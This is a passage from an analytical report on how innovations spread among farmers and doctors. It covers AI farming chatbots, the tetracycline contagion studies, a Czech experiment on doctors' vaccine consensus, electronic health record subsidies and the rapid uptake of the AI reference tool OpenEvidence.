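India's weather office has since launched its own AI monsoon model, as Mukherjee (2026) reported in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*. Farmers already rely partly on government bulletins to judge when the rains will come, so AI can reach them through a familiar channel, whether or not they know AI is involved.

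Chatbots require more from the farmer. The best known is Farmer.Chat, from the non-profit Digital Green, which answers typed or spoken questions and can diagnose a sick plant from a photograph. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reports more than a million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil. An earlier count, in the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*, was 460,000 farmers and extension workers. Use has grown quickly from a low base, since in many African countries fewer than one farmer in ten uses any digital farming technology. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes similar services in India that work in local languages on basic smartphones.

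The survey company 60 Decibels gives the closest look at these users in its *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), for which it telephoned 450 Kenyans picked at random from people who had used Farmer.Chat at least once that year. Half had been to university or polytechnic, and 72% were men, so the app was mostly not reaching the farmers with the least access to advice. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* points to one likely reason. In a survey of over 800 farmers using AI advice, a third did not find the information easy to understand, and the problem was worse among the less educated.

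60 Decibels also compared what farmers did with what the app had told them. Two-thirds said they had taken some action because of their most recent question, and 49% of those actions completely or partly matched the app's answers. That suggests perhaps a third of users had recently done something the app recommended. This is a respectable share for free advice, but well below the 96% who said the app had improved their farming. The survey had no comparison group and left out people who had never tried the app.

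### Whether a human adviser adds anything

Only 7% of the Kenyan Farmer.Chat users surveyed first heard of it from an extension agent, while 41% heard through Digital Green's own training sessions, staff or demonstrations, 26% from friends or family and 24% through social media. When asked which sources they trusted for farming information, 45% named friends, family or community members, 43% social media and 33% extension workers. The pattern is much like the one Ryan and Gross found in Iowa, where salaried promoters spread the news but neighbours had more influence, except that extension workers now also compete with social media.

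There are signs that meeting someone in person helps. Women were more likely than men to have heard of the app at a training session (42% against 15%) and to be making real changes on their farms because of the app (72% against 58%). 60 Decibels thought the training might explain the difference in farm changes, but the women who attended may have been keener to begin with. Some farmers check the advice with a person, and one man described confirming the app's recommendations at his local farm-supply shop before following them.

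Malawi's chatbot for farmers, Ulangizi, answers questions in English or Chichewa over WhatsApp and draws on the agriculture ministry's manuals. The charity Opportunity International has trained hundreds of "farmer support agents" to put questions to it for farmers who have no phone and could not otherwise use it, according to the charity's partner Microsoft. *Farmers Get Agricultural Information Through Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the charity's account of the pilot, concludes that the effect on farmers was positive, based on chat logs, user feedback and surveys of the agents. This evidence cannot show what farmers would have done without the chatbot.

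A human adviser could also limit the damage when the software is wrong. A technology specialist interviewed for Mshale's *How AI is helping some small scale farmers weather a changing climate* (2025) warned that many farmers would never try a chatbot again after a single failure. An agent who spots a wrong diagnosis before the farmer sprays his crop protects the harvest and the farmer's willingness to use the chatbot again. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents catch such errors.

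Randomised evidence on digital advice in general is mixed. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, an opinion article, notes that text-message advice in India and video lessons in Burkina Faso had limited effects. *Phygital extension drives climate-resilient smallholder transitions* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a trial with 1,760 households in 160 villages of Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. Farmers received an advice app through an agent, on their own phones, or through a mixture of the two. Between 2023 and 2025, farmers who used the app directly or through an agent improved more than farmers in control villages. The gains were in less familiar practices, such as planting tree belts and building banks to catch water, while the app added little for well-known ones like crop rotation and manuring. The paper attributes the gains to the combination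 of app and in-person agent, but the trial is only indirect evidence about AI chatbots.

Two trials of Farmer.Chat are under way. One covers 600 villages in Kenya (Abate et al., 2025, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*). In half of them, staff help farmers install the app and show them how to phrase questions. In half the villages in each group, farmers also watch a short video featuring a local farmer, which is meant to make trying something new seem less daunting. The trial runs until March 2027.

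The Ethiopian trial tests the role of human advisers more directly. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, sets out the plan for 317 villages, running until January 2028. In 106 villages, extension agents learn to use the app. In another 106, they get the same training and researchers also encourage them to sign farmers up. The other 105 get no intervention. Comparing the two groups of trained agents should show how much agents add by recommending the app to farmers, beyond using it in their own work.

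The trial may still miss a worthwhile effect on income, because the researchers expect to detect a rise in farm revenue reliably only if it is about 21% or more. An app that raised revenue by 10% could easily appear to have no effect. The Ethiopian plan also has no group of farmers who get the app without an agent, and the Kenyan plan has no group who get it through an agent. Comparing direct access with access through an agent would therefore mean comparing two countries that differ in other ways.

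## Doctors' influence on tetracycline prescribing and Covid vaccination

Doctors influence one another as well as their patients. In the classic study of how they influence one another, sociologists traced the spread of a new antibiotic through four Illinois towns in the mid-1950s. They could only observe who started prescribing it and when, so researchers have argued ever since about whether the doctors copied their colleagues or responded to the same advertising. A Czech experiment during the Covid pandemic avoided this problem by randomly choosing which members of the public would learn what doctors thought of the vaccines.

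### A new antibiotic in four towns

The drug company Lederle launched the first version of tetracycline, an antibiotic that works against a wide range of bacteria, in November 1953. James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied its spread for Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research and published the results in the book *Medical Innovation* (1966). Burt (1987) describes their methods in detail in *Social Contagion and Innovation*. Interviewers reached 126 of the 148 general practitioners, internists and paediatricians in Peoria, Bloomington, Quincy and Galesburg. The researchers added four other doctors who did general work in practice and dropped five whose prescriptions they could not find, leaving 125.

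Doctors may misremember when they first used a drug, so the researchers searched pharmacy records. They checked three consecutive days of prescriptions roughly every month for 16 months, and dated each doctor's adoption from the first tetracycline prescription they found. That date could be later than the doctor's actual first prescription, but never earlier. A doctor who prescribed tetracycline on one working day in five had only about an even chance of showing up in a given month's sample, so doctors who seldom prescribed it would tend to look like later adopters than they were. Coleman, Katz and Menzel held the number of prescriptions constant in many of their comparisons, which reduces the problem.

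The interviewers also asked the doctors where they usually turned for advice about treatment and which three or four colleagues they discussed cases with most often in an ordinary week. Many of those colleagues were outside the sample, so the team interviewed 98 more doctors to fill in the network. Burt's figures show how adoption varied with the number of colleagues who named a doctor.

| Colleagues who named the doctor | Number of doctors | Average month of first tetracycline prescription |
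|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 10.4 |
| One | 31 | 7.9 |
| Two or three | 24 | 7.4 |
| Four or more | 33 | 5.8 |

These averages treat the 16 doctors with no recorded tetracycline prescription as adopting in month 18, though some may never have adopted it. Even so, the best-connected doctors started well before the isolated ones. Coleman, Katz and Menzel concluded that doctors facing an unfamiliar drug had looked to one another for guidance, and that its use had spread through their conversations. Their book became the standard evidence for social contagion among professionals.

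### Advisers or rivals

Burt doubted that tetracycline spread through conversation between doctors. Two doctors who exchange advice with the same people could easily replace each other in those people's eyes, so each has a reason to keep up with the other even if they never speak. Sociologists call such people structurally equivalent. Burt compared each doctor's adoption date with the dates of the colleagues that doctor talked to, and separately with the dates of structurally equivalent doctors. The colleagues' dates predicted almost nothing, but for every month that structurally equivalent doctors delayed, a doctor tended to delay by a little over half a month.

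The original researchers had found that advisers influenced doctors during the first five months. Burt found that this result arose because they had compared each doctor only with colleagues who had already adopted. A doctor who started in month 3 was compared only with colleagues who had started in months 1 to 3, so their dates would look close even without any influence. When Burt made the same selection among the early adopters, the correlation between their dates and their colleagues' was 0.56. When he included colleagues who adopted later or not at all, it fell to 0.03.

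Another, simpler explanation for why well-connected doctors adopted the drug sooner is that they were better informed, which may also be why their colleagues sought them out. Burt scored each doctor's readiness to adopt from traits such as recent training, many journal subscriptions and a belief in keeping up with science. He classed 88% of the most frequently named doctors as predisposed to adopt, against 43% of the others.

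Burt's evidence for rivalry also has weaknesses. He had no adoption dates for doctors outside the pharmacy sample, so he filled in about 40% of the dates in a typical doctor's comparison group. He also had to decide how similar two doctors must be to count as rivals, and he mostly chose settings at which the association was strong, which probably makes rivalry look more important than it was.

He had better evidence for his conclusion that imitation of any kind was not the main force. Imitation starts slowly because at first there is hardly anyone to imitate, yet about 9% of the doctors were prescribing tetracycline within a month. Burt fitted the Bass model and estimated p at 0.081 and q at 0.207 per month. Those values imply a 10–90 time of about 11 months, compared with more than four years for hybrid corn in Iowa. They also imply that about half the adoptions came from imitation. But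 an advertising campaign that built up month by month would also raise the estimate of q, and neither Burt nor the original researchers had data on advertising over time.

### How advertising can look like imitation

*Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) supplied those data. Lederle's budget allowed for 105 mailings to every U.S. doctor in the drug's first year, or about two a week. The company also placed 26 advertisements in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and sent salesmen to call on doctors. One salesman recalled, "We swamped them with Achromycin," using Lederle's brand name for the drug.

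The neglect of advertising is odd, because the study began as advertising research. The drug company Pfizer wanted to know whether to keep advertising in the association's journal, and the Columbia bureau turned the question into a study of how innovations spread. The questionnaire asked about drug companies' newsletters but not about ordinary journal advertisements. Coleman later said he had never seen the towns in the study.

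Van den Bulte and Lilien also thought that doctors needed little advice from colleagues about this drug. Three similar antibiotics were already on the market, and tetracycline cost the same and had fewer side effects. It treated acute infections, so a doctor could see within days whether it worked. Doctors were already enthusiastic about antibiotics. In an observational study of 88 general practitioners in North Carolina, two-thirds gave them to every patient with a respiratory infection, without checking whether bacteria had caused it. Doctors could also react to news without waiting for colleagues. After the American Medical Association and the press publicised the dangers of a rival drug, Chloromycetin, in 1952, its market share fell from 38% to 5% in four months.

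The doctors' own accounts are more mixed. Among those whose latest new drug was tetracycline, 38% said salesmen had influenced them most, and 20% said colleagues had. Salesmen were also the most common first source of information, at 52%, compared with 10% for colleagues. But colleagues were the most common last source before adoption, at 28%, compared with 5% for salesmen. Like the Iowa farmers, the doctors turned to their peers late in the decision, but they relied on them much less than the farmers did.

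An invented example shows how advertising alone could produce a pattern that looks like imitation. Suppose a company advertises at a steady rate, and each month doctors forget a quarter of what they have seen. The stock of remembered advertising then builds up like this:

stock this month = this month's advertising + 0.75 × last month's stock

Suppose also that each unit of stock gives a doctor who has not yet adopted a 4% chance of adopting that month, and that doctors ignore what their colleagues do.

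| Month | Stock of advertising | Chance that a remaining doctor adopts | Colleagues who have already adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 7% | 4% |
| 4 | 2.7 | 11% | 19% |
| 6 | 3.3 | 13% | 37% |

The advertising raises the figures in both of the last two columns. A researcher who had only those columns would see doctors' likelihood of adopting triple as more of their colleagues adopted, and might well conclude that they were copying one another. The sociologist Max Weber made the same point with people who all put up their umbrellas at the start of a shower because of the rain, not because they are following one another.

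To separate the two causes, Van den Bulte and Lilien modelled the chance that a doctor who had not yet adopted would do so in a given month:

log-odds of adopting = a + b × (share of the doctor's contacts who have adopted) + c × (stock of advertising) + effects of the doctor's own traits

Here b measures imitation and c measures advertising. Their data covered 121 of the doctors over 17 months. They counted the advertising pages in three medical magazines and found that a monthly decay of 25%, the rate in the example above, fitted best. They measured exposure to other doctors in four ways, two based on direct contacts and two on structural equivalence.

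Without advertising in the equation, all four estimates of b, the effect of imitation, were positive and statistically significant. In those estimates, the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor whose contacts had all adopted as for one whose contacts had not. With advertising included, none of the four estimates differed significantly from zero, and two were negative. Lederle's advertising had a clear effect, while its competitors' did not. An equation with advertising but no imitation fitted about as well as one with both.

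This is strong evidence against the original finding but weaker evidence that advertising caused the spread. Every doctor has the same advertising figure in a given month, so its apparent effect could come from anything else that rose over time, such as favourable articles in medical journals. Advertising also rose almost in step with the number of adopters, which makes their effects hard to separate. One of the four imitation estimates still implied that a fully exposed doctor's odds of adopting were about 1.7 times as high, and there were too few doctors to rule out an effect of that size. Van den Bulte and Lilien also acknowledged that if advertising makes doctors aware of a drug and colleagues help them judge it, an equation that treats adoption as a single step may hide the colleagues' influence.

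A stricter test compares doctors in the same month, when all see the same advertising but some have more colleagues who have already started prescribing the drug. Peter Marsden and Joel Podolny did this in 1990, and David Strang and Nancy Tuma used a similar approach in 1993. According to Van den Bulte and Lilien, neither pair found that doctors with more prescribing colleagues were significantly more likely to start prescribing it themselves.

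Another researcher later challenged this conclusion using the data set that Van den Bulte and Lilien had built. The new analysis used a multilevel model, which gives each town in each month its own baseline to account for conditions shared by all the doctors there. It found that the network did contribute to adoption and that the advertising result had been misleading. However, a standard model of this kind assumes that the shared conditions are unrelated to the number of colleagues who have adopted. In Illinois the two rose together, so part of the effect attributed to colleagues may have come from the campaign.

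The Illinois records probably cannot settle whether doctors influenced one another's adoption of tetracycline. Well-connected doctors adopted the drug sooner, but the records do not show that they led others to adopt it. If colleagues had any influence, it was too small, or too hard to separate from the effect of the marketing campaign, to detect reliably in a sample of 125 doctors.

### Treatments that are harder to judge

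Colleagues seem to influence a doctor more when the doctor cannot easily see whether a treatment works. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011) studied a new drug for a chronic viral infection that can damage internal organs and sometimes kill. Two other drugs were available, and there was little evidence on how the three compared over the long term. A doctor could not try the new drug on a few patients and know within a week whether it was better.

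The manufacturer gave the researchers records of its sales calls to each doctor, which the Illinois studies had lacked. After allowing for those calls, and for anything that affected all the doctors in a given period, the researchers found that doctors were still more likely to adopt the drug when colleagues they knew had done so. Colleagues who prescribed it heavily had more influence than those who had only tried it. Doctors who considered themselves opinion leaders were often not the ones their colleagues named, and being named by colleagues predicted early adoption better. The researchers agreed not to identify the drug or the company, so others would find the result hard to check.

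Barrenho, Gautier and colleagues, in *Innovation Diffusion Among Coworkers*, used 15 years of data on a complex new operation in England's National Health Service. They studied surgeons who moved between hospitals, because a move changes a surgeon's colleagues but leaves training and temperament much the same. An increase of one standard deviation in a surgeon's connections to peers raised adoption by 16%. Colleagues' adoption had more effect on less experienced surgeons, and a few influential surgeons could speed up the spread or slow it down. Surgeons do not move at random, and some may choose hospitals that already favour the new operation, but this is still better evidence than the timing of adoption in four towns.

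These studies suggest that doctors depend on one another most when a product is risky and its results are slow to appear. An AI tool whose mistakes took months to show up would be more like the drug for the chronic infection than like tetracycline.

### Telling the public what doctors think

Research on whether doctors can persuade the public faces the same difficulty, since people who follow medical advice may differ from others in many ways. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022) addressed it with an experiment in *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*. In February 2021, the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country must join, emailed a short survey for the researchers to the 70% of doctors who communicate with it electronically. Of these, 9,650 (24%) responded. Doctors who were enthusiastic about the vaccines may have been more likely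 to reply, but 88% of Czech doctors later chose to get vaccinated, which is close to what the survey had suggested.

The researchers then asked a broadly representative sample of 2,101 Czech adults to guess the doctors' answers.

| | Doctors who said so | Average public guess | Most common public guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the approved vaccines | 89% | 61% | 50% |
| Vaccinated or intending to be | 90% | 57% | 50% |

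About nine in ten people underestimated the share of doctors who wanted the vaccine. Most believed that the profession was divided, and 81% put the share between 20% and 80%. The researchers suspect that journalists contributed to this by giving equal time to supporters and sceptics, though they did not test that explanation. In a press release from CERGE-EI (2022), an economics institute in Prague, Bauer said that the public probably misjudges expert opinion on other subjects too, such as climate change.

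On 15 March 2021, immediately after the guesses, the researchers showed 1,050 randomly chosen participants three charts of the doctors' real answers. The other 1,051 saw nothing about the survey. Both groups then received further questionnaires every three or four weeks until the end of November. At the start only 9% of the sample had received a vaccine dose, and most people had to wait to become eligible, but every adult was eligible by July.

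Participants' average guess of the share of doctors who trusted the vaccines had been 28 percentage points too low. Two weeks later, those who had seen the charts guessed only about 5 points higher than those who had not. Some people may have forgotten the figure or not believed it. The share who intended to get vaccinated rose by about 3 points.

The effect on vaccination appeared gradually as people became eligible. From July to November, people who had seen the charts were 3.5 to 4.4 percentage points more likely to have had at least one dose. The lower figure uses only the adjustments the researchers had registered in advance. The higher one also adjusts for chance differences at the start, when the people who saw the charts were slightly less likely to be vaccinated and gave slightly lower estimates of doctors' trust in the vaccines. The statistical uncertainty is larger than the gap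 between the two figures. The lower one has a P-value of 0.026, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 6.5 points.

Participants reported their own vaccinations, and those who had seen the charts might have felt pressure to claim a dose they had not received. To check, the researchers had a different polling company ask the same people about vaccination in an unrelated survey. Only two people who had said they were vaccinated now said they were not, one from each group. The researchers also asked for details from official vaccination certificates, and participants who had seen the charts were no less willing or able to provide them. False reports are therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

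The experiment shows less clearly why the charts worked. The comparison group saw no message, so some of the effect might have come from reading anything favourable about vaccines, whatever the source. Vaccination rose mainly among people who had underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccine and among those who had not planned to have it. This gives some support to the researchers' explanation, though they treat these comparisons as tentative.

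### What random assignment adds

Czech adults lived through a government vaccination campaign, changing restrictions and a severe wave of Covid in November 2021. These were outside influences on the whole population, much like Lederle's advertising in Illinois. There, doctors with more colleagues who had adopted the drug had usually also seen more advertising. The Czech experiment randomly assigned who saw the charts, so the campaign and restrictions affected both groups equally, and the only systematic difference between them was the information about doctors.

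Vaccination in the whole sample rose from 9% in March to 77% at the end of November. It rose almost as much in the comparison group, which did not see the charts, and the charts added only about 4 points. If the chamber had announced its survey nationally in March, a simple before-and-after comparison would have led many people to wrongly credit doctors with much of the rise.

An effect of 4 points is modest, but large for such a cheap message. It amounts to one extra vaccination for roughly every 25 people who saw the charts, and a 13 to 16% reduction in the number of unvaccinated people. The most successful low-cost prompts in other vaccination studies, such as reminders, have raised uptake by up to 5 points. The comparison group had still not caught up by the end of November, and people who had seen the charts were about 4 points more likely to want a booster. Learning of doctors' consensus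 therefore seems to have raised the final level of adoption on the S-curve, rather than only bringing adoption forward.

The effect may differ in other settings. The participants belonged to a survey panel and probably paid more attention to the charts than most people would to a leaflet or advertisement. They also read a summary of the whole profession's views, so the experiment does not measure the effect of a recommendation from a patient's own doctor. Trust in doctors also matters, though the Czech Republic is close to the middle of 29 countries on that measure. Most importantly, the message worked by correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what doctors thought, and doctors did agree with each other. Where doctors are split, or the public already knows what they think, publishing a survey of their views would probably change much less.

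## Doctors adopting electronic records and an AI reference tool

American doctors and hospitals moved slowly from paper charts to electronic health records until the federal government paid them to switch. Many of the same doctors then adopted the AI reference tool OpenEvidence within about two years, without being paid to. Anupam Jena, a Harvard physician and health policy professor who studies the tool's users, drew this contrast in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. He said the spread of electronic records "only really occurred after government regulation." Doctors were the users both times, so the difference in speed must come from the technologies and the terms on which doctors got them.

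### Paying hospitals to give up paper

An electronic health record keeps a patient's notes, test results, prescriptions and orders in one computer system. Jha, DesRoches and colleagues (2009), in *Use of Electronic Health Records in U.S. Hospitals*, surveyed almost 3,000 hospitals and found that 1.5% had a comprehensive system in all their clinical units. Another 7.6% had a basic system in at least one unit. Of the hospitals without a system, 74% said they lacked the capital to buy one, 44% worried about the cost of maintaining it, and only 36% cited resistance from doctors.

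Congress tried to solve the money problem with the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, part of the 2009 economic stimulus. From 2011 a doctor could collect up to $44,000 over five years from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, or up to $63,750 over six years from Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Hospital payments started from a base of $2 million, adjusted for the hospital's size and its share of Medicare patients. To qualify, doctors and hospitals had to show "meaningful use" of the software, which at first meant tasks such as entering medication orders by computer. From 2015 Medicare cut the fees of doctors who had not complied, by 1% in the first year and 3% by 2017, and gave non-compliant hospitals smaller annual increases. The programme paid out more than $30 billion.

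The hospital figures below come from the federal government's health technology office, and the figures for office doctors come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

| Year | Hospitals with at least a basic electronic record | Office doctors with any electronic record |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | 42% |
| 2010 | 16% | 51% |
| 2012 | 44% | 72% |
| 2015 | 84% | 87% |

If hospital adoption was going to level off at about 90%, its 10–90 time was roughly seven years. Most of the rise came after the payments began, but other changes at the same time, such as better software, might have contributed.

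*HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) compared hospitals eligible for the Act's payments with hospitals the Act excluded, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Among eligible hospitals, adoption rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year from 2011 to 2015. Among ineligible hospitals, the annual rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The annual rise therefore grew by about 8 points more at eligible hospitals, a difference Adler-Milstein and Jha attributed to the Act. Over five years, that adds up to about 40 points, more than half of the total increase among eligible hospitals.

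This method assumes that both groups would have sped up equally without the Act, which is doubtful. Eligible hospitals had started earlier, and adoption accelerates in the first half of any S-curve, but their earlier start can't explain the whole difference. A rise of 3.2 points a year at around 12% adoption implies a logistic growth constant of about 0.3 per year, and a curve with that constant never rises by more than 7 or 8 points a year. Eligible hospitals averaged almost twice that maximum for five years. The payments are the most likely reason the curve became steeper.

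The Act seems to have had much less effect on doctors in their own offices. Mennemeyer, Menachemi and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of the HITECH Act on Physicians' Adoption of Electronic Health Records*, fitted Bass models to data from before and after it passed. They estimated that the payments had raised the share of office doctors with any electronic record by 7 percentage points at most, and even that estimate was not statistically significant. As a rough check, the share rose from 29% in 2006 to 48% in 2009, and a logistic curve continuing at that pace would have reached about 83% by 2015, close to the actual 87%. However, "any electronic record" includes very limited systems, and the payments may have persuaded doctors to replace these with better ones.

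### OpenEvidence's first two and a half years

OpenEvidence came out in 2023 and is free to health professionals (Philip and Kurian, *OpenEvidence*, 2026). A doctor types in a clinical question and gets a short answer with references to medical journals. American users sign up with the identification number that the federal government issues to licensed providers.

In October 2026 Patel, Finlayson and colleagues published the first large study of the tool's use, *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Information Platform*, in JAMA. They had the platform's records for 952,008 verified American clinicians, including 556,200 doctors. Harvard Medical School reports that the number of clinicians using it monthly rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that they sent about 270 million queries over that period. The researchers used a language model to sort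 the queries by purpose and found that 51.9% were for clinical decisions, especially on treatment, and 13.9% were for diagnosis.

The average doubling time follows from the first and last monthly counts, which are 29 months apart:

29 / log₂(703,265 / 355) = 29 / 10.95 ≈ 2.6 months

This average is a poor guide to how fast use was growing at either end of the period. Use that starts from 355 people can double many times and still be small, and later doublings have to slow down because the number of clinicians is limited. If monthly users had kept doubling every 2.6 months after June 2026, after about five weeks they would have outnumbered the 952,008 clinicians who had ever tried the platform.

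A logistic curve is more realistic. If use levels off at 952,008 and the curve passes through the first and last monthly counts, growth slows from 36% a month at the start to about 8% a month by June 2026, and the 10–90 time is about 14 months. With a ceiling of 1.5 million, which is closer to the total number of American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, the 10–90 time is still only about 16 months. These figures are rough because two points cannot show that growth was logistic, but they are closer to the 11 months implied by Burt's estimates for tetracycline than to the seven years hospitals took to adopt electronic records.

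Most clinicians who tried the tool seem to have kept using it. The 703,265 active in June 2026 were 74% of everyone who had ever used it, and 90% of users came back from one month to the next, according to *OpenEvidence* (Jeannot, 2026), a Swiss doctor's summary of the study. But a clinician who asked only one question in June counts as active.

Young doctors used the AI reference tool most. Those within ten years of graduation used it about two and a half times as much as you would expect from their share of the workforce, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, depending on the specialty, and the share was highest in emergency medicine. A doctor asking about an unfamiliar field gets the most help from the answer but is also least able to spot a mistake in it.

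The study has no data on whether the answers were right or patients did better. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses journal content to the company, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. These ties matter less for a count of users than they would for a judgment of the tool's quality.

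There is little evidence on OpenEvidence's quality. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found only 11 early evaluations. The tool did not invent references, but its accuracy varied in complex cases, and it often confirmed what doctors had already decided. In the studies of prescribing, doctors relied on one another more when a drug's results were slow to appear. OpenEvidence spread fast even though a doctor may not learn for months whether its advice on a chronic illness was good. The references probably helped, because doctors can check them at once. However, according to Jeannot's summary, the editorial accompanying the JAMA study warned that a citation does not guarantee that the tool has interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

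### How many doctors use AI

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, surveyed 1,692 of them in January and February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reported that 81% of doctors use AI professionally, double the share in 2023. Of the 1,342 doctors who answered the question, 72% had brought at least one kind of AI into their practice. The 81% also includes the 9% who did not report using AI but were uncertain which AI tools their practice offered. Some of them may have been using AI without knowing it.

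On the stricter measure, use still rose substantially, from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026. Part of the increase may be because the AMA asked about 17 uses in 2026, up from 15 before. But the AMA's own news release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, and the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations* both give the larger figure, that over 80% of doctors use AI.

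The AMA's figures for particular uses are more informative than either total.

| Use of AI in practice | 2024 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% | +26 |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% | +7 |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% | +16 |
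| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% | +10 |
| Translation | 14% | 18% | +4 |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% | +5 |

Looking up research, which is what OpenEvidence does, rose from the middle of the list of seven uses to the top. Help with diagnosis was the least common use in 2026, which fits the small share of OpenEvidence queries about diagnosis.

Surveys from later in 2026 mostly measure how often doctors use AI. In a November survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, more than half said they used it daily (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). In a survey by Elation Health, which sells electronic records to primary care practices, daily use among primary care clinicians had risen from 45% in mid-2025 to 75% (Yesil, 2026, *Primary Care Doctors Daily AI Usage Hits 75 Percent*). Wolters Kluwer, a publisher that sells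 a rival reference tool, reported in *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* that 52% of doctors used generative AI daily and 9% never did. The share using it several times a day had risen from 10% to 38% in a year.

These figures are not directly comparable with the AMA's 72%, which includes doctors who use AI only once a month. They do suggest that by autumn roughly half of American doctors were using AI daily, and more in primary care. All three companies sell software to clinicians and benefit from the impression that everyone is using AI. Their samples may also lean towards doctors who like technology. eMarketer's *Frequency of AI Use in Clinical Practice Among US Physicians* (2026) cautions that an earlier Doximity survey did not represent the profession as a whole. Doximity's *2026 AI Report* (2026) shows that use in that survey rose from 47% in spring 2025 to 63% the following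 winter. That is a steep rise, and the trend within one company's surveys is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

### Why the reference tool spread faster

The two technologies differed in almost everything that might affect a doctor's decision.

| | Electronic health records | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Patients, insurers and other hospitals share the benefit | Mostly the doctor who asks |
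| Who pays | The hospital or practice, with federal help from 2011 | Drug and medical-device advertisers |
| Whose permission | Hospital managers or practice owners | Usually nobody's |
| Must work be reorganised | Yes, for the whole staff | No |

Electronic hospital records can spare the next doctor from repeating a test, which saves the insurer money, but the doctor who enters the data does the extra work. *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky, Colligan and colleagues, 2016) found that the 57 doctors it observed spent nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients. Some of that paperwork existed before computers, but doctors had reason to doubt that the new system was for their benefit. An answer from OpenEvidence, an AI reference tool, is useful to the doctor straight away, often before the patient has left.

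Electronic records have also helped create demand for AI. Joel Gordon, a family doctor and chief medical information officer, told a journalists' conference in May 2026 that "every chart is now the same size as 'Moby Dick'". Doctors have good reason to want software that summarises charts that long.

Doctors may not keep all of the time that AI saves them. *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Doximity survey in which a fifth of respondents said that AI had already raised expectations of how much work they should do, and another 42% worried that it would. If employers fill the saved time with extra appointments, doctors may become less keen on AI that employers can monitor.

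OpenEvidence is free to doctors because advertisers pay for it, as Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) explains. It remained free when the company released three new models in September 2026, according to Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. The company treats heavy use as proof of trust, arguing in a July 2026 press release that doctors' daily use "cannot be bought, bundled, or engineered into a workflow". The argument has some merit, since doctors would probably stop using a tool that kept failing them. But a free product has to be only slightly better than the alternatives to win users, and a subscription of several hundred dollars a year would be a much harder test. Lederle also sent Illinois doctors a great deal of free information to sell tetracycline.

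Whether doctors need permission to use a tool may matter as much as its price. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* surveyed 54 doctors who care for hospital inpatients, all at one American institution. Two-thirds used AI in their clinical work, and 28 of those 36 used OpenEvidence. The institution had not endorsed any AI tool or connected one to its systems, but it had not blocked any either. A doctor could not have adopted electronic records alone, because a record is useful only if the nurses, the laboratory and the pharmacy use it too. Even doctors who wanted electronic records had to wait for the hospital to buy a system, and hospitals named lack of money as a barrier twice as often as resistance from doctors. The slow spread of electronic records in hospitals is therefore weak evidence that the medical profession is slow to change.

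Because the two technologies differ on all four points and came more than a decade apart, comparing them cannot show which point mattered most. The AMA survey allows a narrower comparison, between kinds of AI used by the same doctors in the same years. Use of research summaries, which a doctor can get alone on a phone, rose by 26 points. Use of AI that documents visits and billing, which someone usually has to buy and connect to the practice's record system, rose by only 7 points. Lack of enthusiasm does not explain the gap, since 57% to 58% of doctors were enthusiastic about documentation tools that only 28% used. Chart summaries fit this pattern less neatly. They also depend on the record system, but their use rose by 16 points, perhaps because practices could turn on a feature in software they already had.

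The AMA survey also asked what would help doctors adopt a tool. Validation of its safety and effectiveness by a trusted body was important to 88%, and assurances about data privacy to 86%. Only 44% thought it important that other doctors they knew were using it. Imitation may matter little for AI, but people often underestimate how much others influence them, and a hospitalist who hears a colleague recommend OpenEvidence may remember only that it worked. Doctors don't always wait for these assurances. In the same survey, 71% were concerned about patient privacy when using tools their institution had not provided, compared with 42% for tools it had, yet the hospitalists were using OpenEvidence without institutional approval.

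### Whether a doctor's involvement makes patients trust AI

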